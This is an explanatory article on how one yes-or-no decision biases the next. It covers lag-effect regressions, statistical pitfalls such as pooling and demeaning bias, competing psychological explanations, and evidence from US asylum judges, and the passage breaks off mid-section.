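# How previous decisions bias the next one in repeated yes-or-no judgments

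## How one yes-or-no decision can influence the next, and how to measure it

Many jobs consist of yes-or-no judgments, one after another. A judge grants or refuses asylum, a bank officer approves or rejects a loan, and a baseball umpire calls a pitch a strike or a ball. Economists and psychologists studying long runs of these judgments have found that the answer to one case often depends a little on the answer to the previous one, even when the cases are unrelated. The same could happen to a reviewer, which here means the person or AI model that approves or rejects each in a stream of proposals from AI systems.

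Suppose a reviewer reads the same borderline proposal twice, having forgotten it in between. She rejects it the first time, when it comes straight after a proposal she approved, and approves it the second time, when it comes straight after one she rejected. The text is the same, so the proposal's merits cannot explain the difference. One such pair proves little, because an unsure reviewer may answer differently on two readings for no particular reason. But if she reads a thousand borderline proposals this way, and approves 40 percent of them after an approval and 60 percent after a rejection, then whether she approves a proposal depends partly on the one before it in the queue.

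The lag effect is the change in the chance of a yes when the previous decision was a yes rather than a no, with the merits of the current case held fixed. For the reviewer above, it is −0.20, or minus 20 percentage points. Relative to what the cases warrant, decisions alternate too often when the lag effect is negative and repeat too often when it is positive, which statisticians call negative and positive autocorrelation. Economists who study employment or spending call the lag effect "state dependence", which Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, define as the causal effect of the previous period's outcome on the current one.

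Several habits of mind could produce a lag effect. The gambler's fallacy is the mistaken belief that, in a random sequence, a run of one outcome makes the other outcome more likely next. The talk slides *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2015) compare a sequence of 21 coin flips as people tend to imagine it with a real one. The imagined sequence switches between heads and tails 14 times in 20 chances and never shows the same side more than twice in a row. The real one switches 10 times and has two runs of five. In a contrast effect, a case looks worse after a strong case and better after a weak one. Anchoring has the opposite effect, drawing the current judgment toward the previous case or decision. A serial position effect is a change in decisions with a case's place in the session, regardless of the previous decision. A tired reviewer who rejects more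 cases toward noon shows a serial position effect but may show no lag effect.

### The basic regression

Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone shows the same case to the same judge twice, so researchers have to estimate the lag effect from records of different cases. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, the published study behind those slides, did so for asylum judges, loan officers and umpires with one simple regression. Write 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and let Y(t) be a person's decision on case number t:

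Y(t) = c + b × Y(t − 1) + controls + error

Here b is the lag effect. With no controls, if c is 0.55 and b is −0.10, the chance of a yes is 55 percent after a no and 45 percent after a yes.

If cases arrive in random order and only merit counts, b should be zero. Random order means that the strength of one case does not help predict the strength of the next. If answers also depend only on merit, the previous answer cannot help predict the current one once the person's general leniency is known. An estimate of b that differs clearly from zero therefore means that something besides merit affects the decision, the order is not random, or the analyst has not accounted for leniency properly.

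The controls are meant to rule out the last two. They can include the features of the current case, the time of day, and how often the person says yes in general. If the correct answer is recorded, as it is with pitch tracking in baseball, the analyst can control for that too, and any remaining lag effect is then a pattern of mistakes. Chen and colleagues also looked two decisions back, comparing what follows yes-yes, no-yes and yes-no with what follows no-no, to test whether a streak affects the next decision more than a single decision does.

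### How many decisions the lag effect reverses

A lag effect of −0.033 sounds small, and it is hard to say what it does to a caseload. The reversal rate translates it. This is the estimated share of decisions that would have gone the other way without the lag effect, and for a negative b Chen and colleagues derive it as

reversal rate = −2 × b × a × (1 − a)

where a is the approval rate, the share of all cases that a decision-maker answers with a yes.

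In the regression, the estimated chance of a yes is −b × a above the approval rate a after a no, and −b × (1 − a) below it after a yes. Noes make up a share 1 − a of previous decisions and yeses a share a, so each error contributes −b × a × (1 − a) when weighted by how often it occurs, and the two add up to −2b × a × (1 − a). The derivation assumes that the approval rate would be the same without the bias.

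The largest estimate of b that Chen and colleagues report for asylum judges is −0.033. With that value and an approval rate of a = 0.5, the chance of a yes is 51.65 percent after a no and 48.35 percent after a yes. The reversal rate is 2 × 0.033 × 0.25, or about 1.7 percent of decisions. With the same b and an approval rate of 90 percent, it is 0.6 percent. Someone who gives the same answer nearly every time has little room to alternate, so researchers often look separately at moderate decision-makers, whose approval rates are near one half. Each study sets its own cut-off for "moderate."

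Some reversals turn a wrong answer into a right one, so Chen and colleagues give a second formula for the net increase in the mistake rate due to the lag effect. The increase is (2g − 1) × R / (1 − 2R), where R is the reversal rate (from a regression that controls for the correct answer) and g is the share of decisions that are correct. For a reviewer who is right 75 percent of the time, a reversal rate of 1.65 percent raises the mistake rate by about 0.85 percentage points. The net increase is zero for a reviewer who is right half the time.

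The estimate of b also averages over easy and hard cases. If four in five proposals are so clear that no previous decision could sway the reviewer, an overall lag effect of −0.033 means an effect of about −0.165 on the remaining fifth, which includes the borderline proposals.

### Lenient and strict deciders in one pool

Several natural ways of handling the data give a wrong estimate of b. Suppose one judge approves 80 percent of cases and another 20 percent, each decides 1,000 cases, and neither has any lag effect. An analyst pools all 2,000 decisions. The lenient judge made 800 of the 1,000 yeses, so the decision after a yes is usually hers too. As a result, 68 percent of the decisions that follow a yes are yeses, compared with 32 percent of those that follow a no. The regression gives a lag effect of +0.36, when the true effect is zero.

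If both judges had a true lag effect of −0.033, the pooled estimate would still be about +0.34. Even pooling two judges with approval rates of 55 and 45 percent adds a false +0.01, enough to cancel nearly a third of an effect of −0.033.

*Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) uses real data to estimate how much working more than 1,000 hours in one year raises the chance of doing so again the next year. There is an effect, but a model that ignores lasting differences between people makes it look about twice as large.

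A person's decision threshold can also drift over time. In *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, Gupta and Brody (2022) simulated an agent that compared each noisy observation with a threshold that drifted slowly over 5,000 trials. The agent's past choices had no effect on its later ones, yet it appeared to repeat them. This apparent tendency was stronger after errors than after correct choices, because a threshold that has drifted far produces both more errors and a more persistent bias toward one answer.

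Other researchers had proposed a correction for drift. They reasoned that a choice cannot cause an earlier choice, so any association that runs backward in time must come from drift and can be subtracted from the association that runs forward. Gupta and Brody found that this works when drift is the only source of association. When they gave the simulated agent a real reaction to its previous choice, the correction often distorted that reaction, even without drift. For example, in a plain record of yeses and noes, if each yes makes the next yes less likely, yeses will also have fewer yeses just before them, so the subtraction removes the real effect along with the false one. Gupta and Brody prefer to fit the drift and the reaction in a single model, which recovered both from simulated data.

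### Subtracting each decider's own average

One way to correct for pooling is to subtract each person's average from each of their decisions, so that each person is compared only with themselves. This method, which econometricians call demeaning or using fixed effects, overcorrects when there are few decisions per person.

Independent decisions in a short session can seem to alternate. Suppose a session of six independent decisions contains three yeses and three noes. For any yes, the other five decisions are two yeses and three noes, so the chance that the next decision is a yes is 40 percent. For any no, the other five include three yeses, so the chance is 60 percent. The difference is a lag effect of −0.20. Subtracting the session's mean turns each yes into +0.5 and each no into −0.5. These six numbers must sum to zero, so any two of them correlate at −1/5. The correlation is also −1/5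 with four yeses and two noes, and in general it is −1/(n − 1) for n decisions.

The regression has the same problem. *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators* (2024) explains that demeaning makes the errors correlate with the lagged outcome. The resulting bias is called Nickell bias, after a 1981 paper by the economist Stephen Nickell. *Real-time Monitoring of Economic Shocks using Company Websites* (2025) gives his approximation for its size as −(1 + b)/(T − 1), where b is the true lag effect and T is the number of periods. With no true lag effect, the bias is about −0.20 for six decisions, −0.043 for 24 and −0.0025 for 400. It is therefore fairly small for a judge with hundreds of recorded cases, but in a session of six decisions it is six times as large as the −0.033 effect that the analyst may be looking for.

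Chen and colleagues avoid the negative bias of ordinary demeaning by measuring a person's leniency without the current decision, using either a moving average of the last few decisions or the average across the rest of the record. They acknowledge that the moving average covers too few decisions to measure leniency precisely. Any leniency the controls miss pushes the estimate up, which can hide alternation or produce a false finding of repetition, but cannot produce a false finding of alternation. Their results with ordinary demeaning are similar but, as expected, somewhat more negative.

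### Selecting what follows a streak

Some analysts skip the regression and look at what comes after a yes, or after several yeses in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this method is biased. Their smallest example uses three flips of a fair coin. In six of the eight possible sequences, at least one heads is followed by another flip.

| Sequence | Flips right after a heads | Share of heads among them |
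|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six sequences are equally likely, and the average of the last column is 5/12, or about 42 percent, not the one half most people expect. The coin is fair. The shortfall arises because the average gives each sequence equal weight, although HHH contributes two heads after heads and HTT contributes a single tails. Pooling the flips in the table gives four heads and four tails. When the *New York Times* reported the four-flip version, in which the average share is 40.5 percent, *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (2015) objected that exactly half of all heads are followed by heads. That is also true, but it pools the flips instead of averaging across sequences.

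The same problem arises if heads are approvals and each sequence is one reviewer's short session. If an analyst calculates each reviewer's approval share after an approval and then averages across reviewers, independent decisions will appear to alternate. With n independent decisions per reviewer, the difference between the share after a yes and the share after a no is off by −1/(n − 1) on average, whatever the approval rate. With six decisions that is −1/5 again, and Miller and Sanjurjo point out that the streak bias and the demeaning bias are closely related. Pooling the decisions of many reviewers shrinks the bias but brings back the problem of mixing lenient and strict reviewers.

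The bias grows with longer streaks. In 100 fair flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is only 35 percent. This bias affected a 1985 basketball study by Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky, who had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each and found no reliable sign that players shoot better after a run of hits. In their analysis, a random shooter would have appeared to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the average difference rose from +3 to +13 percentage points. Ritzwoller and Romano reanalysed the same data but found consistent evidence against randomness for just one of the 26 players. They argue that only much larger data sets could settle the question.

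Both pairs of authors recommend permutation tests. The analyst shuffles the order of a person's yeses and noes many times and computes the same statistic on each shuffled record. The shuffled records have the same bias as the real one, so a measured effect of −0.20 in a six-decision session would look ordinary among them. Ritzwoller and Romano show that, for the streak statistics they study, only permutation tests hold the false-alarm rate at exactly the level the analyst sets. However, shuffling also removes slow drifts, so a reviewer whose standards drift will stand out from her shuffled records even if she has no lag effect.

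### Cases that do not arrive in random order

Even a perfectly fair reviewer's decisions will show a pattern if her cases have one. Strong cases may come in waves, say when a war sends many refugees with good claims to the same court, and then yeses will follow yeses. As with the two judges above, if some stretches of the queue contain 80 percent good cases and others 20 percent, a flawless reviewer shows a lag effect of +0.36. Chen and colleagues argue that most departures from random order are of this kind, which would hide a reviewer's tendency to alternate rather than create the appearance of one. That is plausible for a court that hears cases in the order of filing, but less so for a queue arranged by hand, because a clerk who spreads the strong cases evenly among the weak ones makes case quality alternate.

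Batches with a fixed make-up have the same effect. If every batch of six holds four good files and two bad ones in random order, the next file in the batch is good 60 percent of the time after a good file and 80 percent of the time after a bad one. A reviewer who never errs therefore has an approval rate that is 0.20 lower after an approval than after a rejection. The loan-officer experiment had this design, which can be corrected for by controlling for the true quality of the current file.

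Data cleaning can also create a pattern. Asylum applicants often come as families, and relatives nearly always receive the same decision, so researchers count a family as one case. When the files don't show who is related, researchers use matching decisions as one clue. But if they merge neighbouring cases partly because the decisions match, the neighbouring cases left separate will tend to have different decisions. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a strict rule, merging applicants only if, among other things, they had the same lawyer and the same or consecutive hearing times. The rule probably misses some families, which makes decisions look more repetitive, the opposite of what the researchers set out to show.

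Serial position effects are open to similar doubts. Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that Israeli judges' parole decisions changed over the course of a session, apparently from fatigue. Critics replied that the judges might have ordered the cases by difficulty, and a simulation showed that the effect could be overestimated if approvals took longer than rejections. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of credit officers at a bank, addresses the ordering problem because an electronic workflow system, not the officers, sets the sequence of applications. The researchers also tested whether loan repayment rates varied with the time of day when officers handled the applications.

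## Why a previous decision might matter: the competing explanations

Several habits or motives could produce a lag effect that survives these checks, and they do not all bias the next decision in the same direction. *Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) describes a judge who has just handed down a long sentence for a gruesome crime and must now sentence a typical defendant. If the long sentence acts as an anchor, the judge adjusts too little from it and gives the typical defendant too long a term. If the judge compares the two crimes, the ordinary one looks mild and the term is too short. Laboratory experiments on sentencing have produced both effects.

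The sign of the lag effect therefore helps narrow down the explanations but can't single one out. Under five of the seven explanations below, people alternate, and under the other two they may either alternate or repeat. To tell the explanations apart, researchers look at what happens after two yeses in a row, whether the order of the last two decisions matters, and whether the effect changes when neighbouring cases are alike or when the current case is clear-cut.

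### The gambler's fallacy as an imagined urn

In 2002 the economist Matthew Rabin published a model of people who expect short random sequences to even out. They behave as if each outcome were a ball drawn from a small urn and not put back, so every black ball makes the next one more likely to be white. Chen and colleagues extended the model from predictions to decisions. Their decision-maker starts each case with an expectation from the imagined urn, then combines it with what the case itself shows.

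Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each one is good or bad regardless of the others. A reviewer imagines that they are drawn from an urn of six, three of them good, and believes each of her decisions is right. She gives the first proposal a 0.5 probability of being good. If she approves it, she thinks two good proposals remain among five, so the probability for the next one falls to 0.4. If she rejects it, she thinks three good ones remain among five, so the probability rises to 0.6. After two approvals, she thinks one good proposal remains among four, which gives 0.25. These estimates would be correct if the proposals really came from such an urn, but the true probability is 0.5 every time.

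She then reads the proposal, which leaves a favourable or an unfavourable impression. Half the time the impression is accurate. The other half it carries no information and is favourable as often as proposals in general are good. In the formula of Chen and colleagues, her belief that the proposal is good becomes

belief = [m × S + (1 − m) × g] × P / g

where S is 1 for a favourable impression and 0 for an unfavourable one, m is the chance that the impression is accurate, g is the true share of good proposals, and P is her expectation before reading. With m and g both at 0.5, a favourable impression gives 1.5 × P. That is 0.9 if she rejected the previous proposal and 0.6 if she approved it. If she approves only when she is at least 70 percent sure, the same favourable impression leads to a yes after a no and to a no after a yes. A reviewer who understood that the proposals were independent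 would be 75 percent sure in both situations and would approve both times.

The formula is a shortcut that breaks down when P is far from g. After two rejections P is 0.75, and a favourable impression gives a probability of 1.125, which is impossible. The error comes from dividing by g, the actual frequency of favourable impressions, when Bayes' rule requires dividing by the frequency she expects. With that correction, her belief is 0.82 after a rejection and 0.67 after an approval. These values are closer together, but a bar of 0.7 still falls between them.

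In this example the reviewer approves half of the second proposals after a no and none after a yes, a lag effect of −0.5. Real effects are much smaller, partly because real evidence varies in strength and most of it is not so close to the bar. The example also shows what shrinks the effect:

- If impressions are accurate 90 percent of the time, a favourable one leaves her 97 percent sure after a no and 93 percent sure after a yes (by Bayes' rule), and she approves both.
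- If she imagines an urn of 20 instead of six, the figures with the original impressions are 77 and 73 percent, and again she approves both. As the urn grows without limit, she becomes a correct reasoner.

In the first of these cases she misunderstands chance as badly as before, but her mistake no longer changes her answer. Chen and colleagues point out that if experienced people alternate less, they may be getting more information from each file, or believe that they are, while their expectations about streaks remain as wrong as a beginner's. Most earlier research on the gambler's fallacy studied bets and predictions, where people have no case to inspect and their expectations alone determine the answer.

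The model also predicts weaker alternation among people who think nearly all cases are good or nearly all are bad, and stronger alternation after a streak. For the streak prediction, Chen and colleagues assume that the urn refills after every third draw and that the decision-maker does not know which of the three draws she is on, so she gives each a chance of one third. With the urn of six, she expects the next case to be good with the following probabilities.

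| Last two decisions, older first | If first draw | If second draw | If third draw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| yes, no | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| no, yes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| yes, yes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The latest decision affects her expectation on two of the three possible draws, and the older one on only one. A recent yes therefore counts for more than an older yes, which is why the two middle rows differ even though each contains one yes and one no. If she knew she was on the third draw, the two rows would be the same.

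### The contrast effect

In this explanation, the previous case changes how good the current one looks, regardless of what the reviewer expected before opening it. Suppose she scores proposals out of ten, approves those that score at least 7, and shifts each score away from the previous one by a tenth of the gap between them. A proposal that deserves 7.1 gets about 6.9 and fails if it follows a 9, but gets about 7.4 and passes if it follows a 4.

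Approved cases tend to be stronger than rejected ones, so the contrast effect also makes the lag effect negative. Its prediction for streaks depends on how far back the reviewer compares. If she compares a case only with the one just before it, the decision before last does not matter, so two yeses in a row have no more effect than one. If she also compares it, more weakly, with the case before that, the contrast effect predicts the pattern in the urn table. It also predicts that an outstanding case hurts the next case more than one that barely passed does.

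### Why decisions alone may not tell the two apart

The gambler's fallacy acts before the reviewer has seen the next case, and the contrast effect acts after. One reviewer approves a proposal, expects the next to be worse, and needs more convincing than she should. Another approves a proposal and expects nothing in particular of the next, but finds it disappointing compared with the last one. Both reviewers end up with the same record, a yes followed by an undeserved no.

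An analyst might hope to separate the two by adding the quality of the previous case, Q(t − 1), to the regression:

Y(t) = c + b × Y(t − 1) + d × Q(t − 1) + controls + error

In the simple urn model, people react only to the previous yes or no, so d should be zero. If they react to how good the previous case was, d should be negative. In the asylum and loan data, Chen and colleagues found that the next decision depended on the previous decision but not reliably on the previous case's quality. They take this as evidence for the gambler's fallacy, though weak evidence, for two reasons.

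One problem is that researchers have only a rough proxy for quality, such as a score predicted from the file. The judge's own decision may reflect the strength of the case better than the proxy does, and then b picks up the contrast effect while d stays near zero. The other problem is that d can also be negative under the gambler's fallacy if the urn model is made more realistic. In a later model by Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, people react more strongly to a previous outcome the surer they are of it. An excellent case is clearly good, so people expect another good case less after it than after a borderline approval.

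The gambler's fallacy can also lead to the contrast effect, since a reviewer who expects a weak case may then see the case in front of her as weak. Researchers could separate the two by measuring her expectation before she sees the case, for instance by asking how likely the next file is to be good. They can do this in a laboratory, but court and baseball records contain no such measurement, so Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy without ruling out the contrast effect.

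### Anchoring through memory

Anchoring pulls judgments toward the previous case. A common account in psychology is that considering a possible answer, even one you reject, brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then influence the next estimate. This explains the pull, but not why judgments sometimes move toward the previous case and sometimes away from it.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2020), in *Memory, Attention, and Choice*, offer one mechanism for both. Their subject is what buyers will pay. A traveller used to paying $1 for water downtown sees a $4 bottle at the airport, finds the price outrageous and refuses to buy. A frequent flyer sees the same bottle, remembers other airport prices and hardly notices. In their model, what a person sees calls up similar past experiences, and the average of these forms a norm, the person's idea of what is usual. The judgment starts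 at the norm and adjusts toward what is actually there:

judged value = norm + w × (actual value − norm)

The weight w measures how much attention the surprise attracts. It is zero when the actual value equals the norm and grows with the proportional difference between them. When w is below 1, the judgment stays too close to the norm, which psychologists call assimilation. If the surprise is big enough to raise w above 1, the judgment overshoots the actual value, which they call contrast.

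How much an experience contributes to the norm depends on its similarity to the current case. In the model's main version, a memory at distance D from the current case has strength exp(−k × D²), where k sets how sharply recall favours close matches. Its share of the norm is its strength divided by the total strength of all memories. With k at 0.5, a memory at distance 1 and another at distance 2 get 82 and 18 percent. The closer memory makes the other harder to recall, though the person still has it. Distance can include time, in which case recent experiences come to mind more easily.

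Extending the model from prices to yes-or-no reviews gives a lag effect whose sign depends on the pair of cases. Suppose a proposal deserves a 6, the bar is 6.5, and the reviewer's norm is the previous proposal, which was of the same kind. For illustration, let w be 0.4 for small surprises and 1.3 for large ones.

| Previous proposal | Decision on it | Judged value of the 6 | Decision on the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
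| 7 | yes | 6.6 | yes |
| 5 | no | 5.4 | no |
| 10 | yes | 4.8 | no |
| 2 | no | 7.2 | yes |

The reviewer repeats her previous decision when the two proposals are similar in quality and makes the opposite one when their quality is very different. If the previous proposal was of another kind altogether, it hardly comes to mind, so her decision on it should have almost no effect on the next one.

The more varied the cases a person has seen, the more easily an unusual case reminds them of similar ones, and the less it surprises them. If two reviewers' past cases both average 5, a 9 may raise the norm to 7 for the reviewer whose cases were much alike and to 8 for the one whose cases were varied. The surprise is then 2 points for the first reviewer and 1 point for the second. Bordalo and colleagues therefore predict weaker contrast effects in people with more varied experience.

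In *Path Dependency in Physician Decisions*, Jin, Tang and colleagues (2024) use this model to explain why emergency doctors tend to repeat their previous decision. Because the model can explain either repeating or reversing the previous decision, it is hard to refute unless researchers measure the similarity of cases separately from the decisions.

### Self-imposed quotas and learning where to set the bar

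If a decision-maker can say yes only a limited number of times, each yes leaves fewer for later cases. None of the asylum judges, loan officers or umpires had an official quota, but people may set their own. Suppose a reviewer allows herself five approvals in ten proposals. After one approval, she has four left for nine proposals. This is like drawing from an urn without replacement, except that she is following her own rule, not making a mistake about chance.

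Under a quota, only the number of recent yeses should matter, not their order. A reviewer who must approve five of ten proposals has four approvals left for the last eight whether she approved the first and rejected the second or the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore test for quotas by holding the share of recent yeses fixed and checking whether the latest decision still matters. The test would fail for someone who follows a quota but remembers only her last decision, because her count of recent yeses would depend entirely on that decision.

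Learning can produce alternation even without a cap on approvals. A new reviewer may believe that about half of all proposals deserve approval without knowing how good a proposal must be to fall in the better half. After an approval, she has slight evidence that her bar is too low, so she raises it a little, and after a rejection she lowers it. If she sets the bar by the average of everything she has seen, her tenth proposal counts for one tenth of that average and her 500th for one five-hundredth. The effect of the previous decision should therefore fade with experience. The latest decision should also count no more than earlier ones, unless she gives recent cases extra weight. Learning should have no such effect where a rule fixes the bar, as it does for the strike zone in baseball.

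### Looking fair to people who misjudge streaks

The decision-maker may understand chance but be judged by people who do not. If a promotion committee or an electorate takes five refusals in a row as a sign of harshness, a judge who cares about their opinion has a reason to grant the sixth case, even if she knows it is weak. Her record then shows the same alternation as if she misunderstood chance herself, including the stronger reaction to streaks. The two explanations can be told apart by varying the audience, because a concern for reputation should affect her decisions more under scrutiny and not at all when nobody will see their order.

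Some people may also dislike being harsh twice in a row, even when no one is watching. Chen and colleagues suggest that this dislike could come from the gambler's fallacy, when someone takes a short run of refusals as proof that she has become too harsh.

Another version of this explanation applies to baseball because two teams compete for the umpire's calls. An umpire who has called a doubtful pitch against the batter may favor him on the next pitch to compensate. If so, the reaction should be strongest after close or wrong calls and weak after obviously correct ones. Chen and colleagues test this prediction with pitch tracking.

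### Wanting to be consistent

A reviewer who has just approved one proposal may find it awkward to reject a similar one. *Autocorrelation in Sequential Medical Decisions*, an early set of slides by the team that studied the emergency doctors, attributes the repetition to a desire for immediate consistency with oneself and traces that desire to "thinking aversion". In this account, a doctor can draw on several kinds of information about a patient, and working out which to rely on takes effort, so she keeps the rule she used for the last patient.

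If a doctor applies the rule used for the last patient to a similar one, the decision will be the same. When consecutive patients differ, Jin and colleagues predict that decisions will alternate. This could happen if a doctor who has just admitted a patient because of his blood pressure keeps looking mainly at blood pressure and sends home the next patient, who has other danger signs. Repetition can still be more common overall if most consecutive patients are alike.

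The slides list other reasons a decision might repeat the previous one. In the hot-hand fallacy, the reverse of the gambler's fallacy, people expect a trend to continue, so a doctor who has just seen a severe case may expect the next one to be severe. If that were the cause, the severity of the previous case should predict the current decision. A doctor's mood could also carry over, since treating someone gravely ill may make her more sympathetic to the next patient. In that case, she should also be more likely to do other sympathetic things, such as prescribe painkillers.

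### What each explanation predicts

Chen and colleagues derive the predictions about streaks and order for the gambler's fallacy, the contrast effect, quotas and learning. They link stronger alternation between similar cases to coarse thinking, the habit of lumping such cases together. Most of the remaining entries are inferences from the mechanisms. "Clear-cut" refers to the current case.

| Explanation | Sign of the lag effect | Two yeses in a row, compared with one | Order of the last two decisions | Similar neighbouring cases | Clear-cut cases |
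|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Negative | Stronger | Latest counts more | More negative, if she pictures one urn for each kind of case | Little effect |
| Contrast effect | Negative | Same if she compares only with the last case, otherwise stronger | Latest counts more | More negative, if she compares like with like | Little effect |
| Anchoring through memory | Positive or negative | Depends on how similar the cases are | Latest counts more | Positive if close in quality, negative if far apart | Little effect |
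| Self-imposed quota | Negative | Stronger | No difference | No difference | Effect remains once the quota runs out |
| Learning where to set the bar | Negative | Stronger | No difference, unless recent cases get extra weight | No difference | Little effect |
| Looking fair to observers | Negative | Stronger | Latest counts more | More negative, if observers group like cases | Little effect if observers can see the merits |
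| Wanting to be consistent | Positive for similar cases, negative for distinct ones | No clear prediction | Latest counts more | Positive | Little effect |

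## Asylum judges: evidence from court records

Immigration judges in the United States decide unrelated asylum claims one after another, in an order they do not choose. To win, an applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution at home, and that race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group is a central reason for the persecution. The judge orders the deportation of applicants who lose, and they may face prison, torture or death in the country they fled.

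Chen and colleagues studied immigration court records from 1985 to 2013, obtained through a freedom-of-information request. They kept a decision only if they knew its place in the order and the judge's previous decision came on the same day or the working day before. They also dropped judges with fewer than 100 cases and courts with fewer than 1,000. That left 150,357 decisions by 357 judges in 45 courts. The judges granted asylum in 29 percent of them.

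A hearing typically lasts several hours. A government lawyer cross-examines the applicant and argues against asylum, and 94 percent of applicants have their own lawyer. The average judge decided about two asylum cases a day, so any influence of the previous decision has to last through hours of new evidence and sometimes overnight.

Asylum cases are either affirmative or defensive. In an affirmative case, the applicant came forward to ask for asylum, and the judge sees the claim only after an asylum officer has declined to grant it. In a defensive case, the government has already caught the applicant or begun removal, and the applicant asks for asylum as a defence. Defensive cases make up 44 percent of the sample.

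Each court randomly assigns new cases among its judges, eight on average, and each judge hears cases in the order they came in. A wave of strong cases therefore reaches the whole court, not just one judge. Some cases are heard out of order, for instance when an applicant files on an additional issue or fails to appear. Chen and colleagues argue that these exceptions usually result from something the applicant did months earlier and so are unrelated to the judge's latest decision.

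Judges differ widely in how often they grant asylum. Over one four-year period in the New York court, two judges granted it in fewer than 10 percent of their cases and three granted it in more than 80 percent.

### What the regression holds fixed

In a pooled estimate, differences that large would hide a small effect of the previous decision, so Chen and colleagues add four groups of controls to the basic regression.

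- The judge's own grant rate for applicants of the same nationality and case type, leaving out the current case. This accounts for lasting leniency, including leniency toward particular countries.
- The number of grants among the judge's last five decisions, which picks up moods and slow changes of standard.
- The court's grant rate for that nationality and type, and the number of grants in the five latest cases of the judge's colleagues. Both leave out the judge's own decisions, so they can pick up a wave of strong cases without absorbing the judge's habits.
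- Features of the current case: nationality and type, whether the applicant has a lawyer, the size of the family, and whether the hearing fell in the morning, at lunchtime or in the afternoon.

The regression controls for the number of grants in a judge's last five decisions, so it compares, for example, two judges who each granted two of their last five cases, where only one of them granted the latest case. This comparison measures the reaction to a grant because it is the latest, beyond any reaction to recent grants in general. If judges also react to a grant from three cases ago, the count captures both that reaction and their leniency without separating them. The estimates below therefore measure a slightly narrower effect than the lag effect defined at the start.

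In their online appendix, Chen and colleagues repeat the analysis with judge fixed effects. This method makes independent decisions seem to alternate when there are few per person, but the asylum judges average about 420 decisions each, and the method makes little difference. The full-sample estimate changes from −0.5 to −0.7 percentage points, and the estimate for the narrowest sample stays at −3.3.

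### How large the lag effect is

Chen and colleagues start with all the decisions and then narrow the sample in steps, each time keeping the cases where they expect a stronger reaction. The last column shows 95 percent confidence ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Sample | Decisions | Lag effect, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 150,357 | −0.5 | −1.1 to +0.1 |
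| Without extreme judges | 80,733 | −1.1 | −1.9 to −0.3 |
| Also on the same day as the previous case | 36,389 | −1.6 | −2.8 to −0.3 |
| Also of the same type as the previous case | 23,990 | −3.3 | −4.8 to −1.7 |

A judge counts as extreme for a given decision if she grants fewer than 20 percent or more than 80 percent of other cases of the same nationality and type. The same judge can therefore be extreme for one country and not for another.

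Across all decisions the effect is tiny and not clearly different from zero. It grows sixfold by the last row, but some steps are better supported than others. Chen and colleagues tested each step and found a reliable difference between extreme judges, whose lag effect was +0.4 points, and other judges, whose lag effect was −1.1. The type of case mattered even more. The lag effect was −3.3 points after a case of the same type and +1.7, which is within the range of chance, after a case of the other type. The effect was also stronger after a same-day case than after any recent case, but the difference was smaller than its margin of error. That direction fits coin-flip experiments in which a pause weakens the gambler's fallacy.

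Part of the gap between extreme and other judges arises because extreme judges have less room to show a lag effect. If a judge who grants 5 percent of cases refused every applicant who followed a grant, her grant rate would be only about 5 points lower after a grant than after a refusal. To check whether this limit produced the result, Chen and colleagues fitted a model in which each decision depends on whether a score on a continuous scale crosses a threshold. In this model too, the other judges showed reliable alternation and the extreme judges did not.

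For the last row, Chen and colleagues estimate a reversal rate of 1.6 percent, or about 380 of the 23,990 decisions. That rate implies that judges in this sample approved close to half of cases, well above the 29 percent for all cases. The approval rate is higher because the sample excludes judges who refuse almost everyone. Under the formula's assumptions, half of the reversals were refusals of people who would otherwise have won, and half were grants to people who would otherwise have lost. The full sample has more than six times as many decisions, but its estimate also implies a few hundred reversals, as one would expect if nearly all of the alternation came from the narrower group.

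The result does not depend much on the definition of a grant. Judges can refuse asylum but still bar the government from sending someone back to a particular country, a weaker form of protection. When Chen and colleagues counted this as a grant, the estimate was −2.9 points instead of −3.3.

### Which judges alternate, and after which cases

Within the narrowest sample, some judges and some pairs of cases account for most of the effect. Granting asylum to the previous applicant lowered the current applicant's chance of a grant by 6.2 percentage points if both came from the same country and by 2.0 points if they came from different countries.

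The result for different countries also makes it unlikely that mistakes in grouping families created the alternation, because relatives nearly always share a nationality.

Moderate judges, whose grant rate for the relevant nationality and type was between 30 and 70 percent, had a lag effect of −6.8 points. The effect was about zero for the rest of the sample, which excludes the extreme judges. At an approval rate of one half, an effect this large reverses 3.4 percent of decisions by the formula, or one in 29. These subgroup figures are less certain than the −3.3-point estimate because they come from adding terms in regressions on fewer than 24,000 decisions.

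Experience reduced the effect. Judges with less than the median eight years in post had a lag effect of −4.8 points, compared with −1.6 for the others. The two groups might differ for reasons other than experience, since lenient and strict judges may leave the job at different times. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each judge's earlier and later decisions, and found that the lag effect was about 4.6 points weaker after eight years in post.

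The previous decision has less effect on experienced judges, which fits the gambler's fallacy if they get more information from each hearing. But the effect would also fade with time if judges were learning what standard to apply, so this result alone is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### What the order of earlier decisions shows about quotas

No one gives these judges a quota, but a judge could set one for herself. If she did, her next decision should depend on how many of her last five cases she granted, not on which ones.

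The main regression already holds that number fixed, and the latest decision still matters. Chen and colleagues then looked at the last two decisions separately, in a sample of 10,652 cases where all three applicants in a row had the same type of case. They measured each pattern against two denials in a row:

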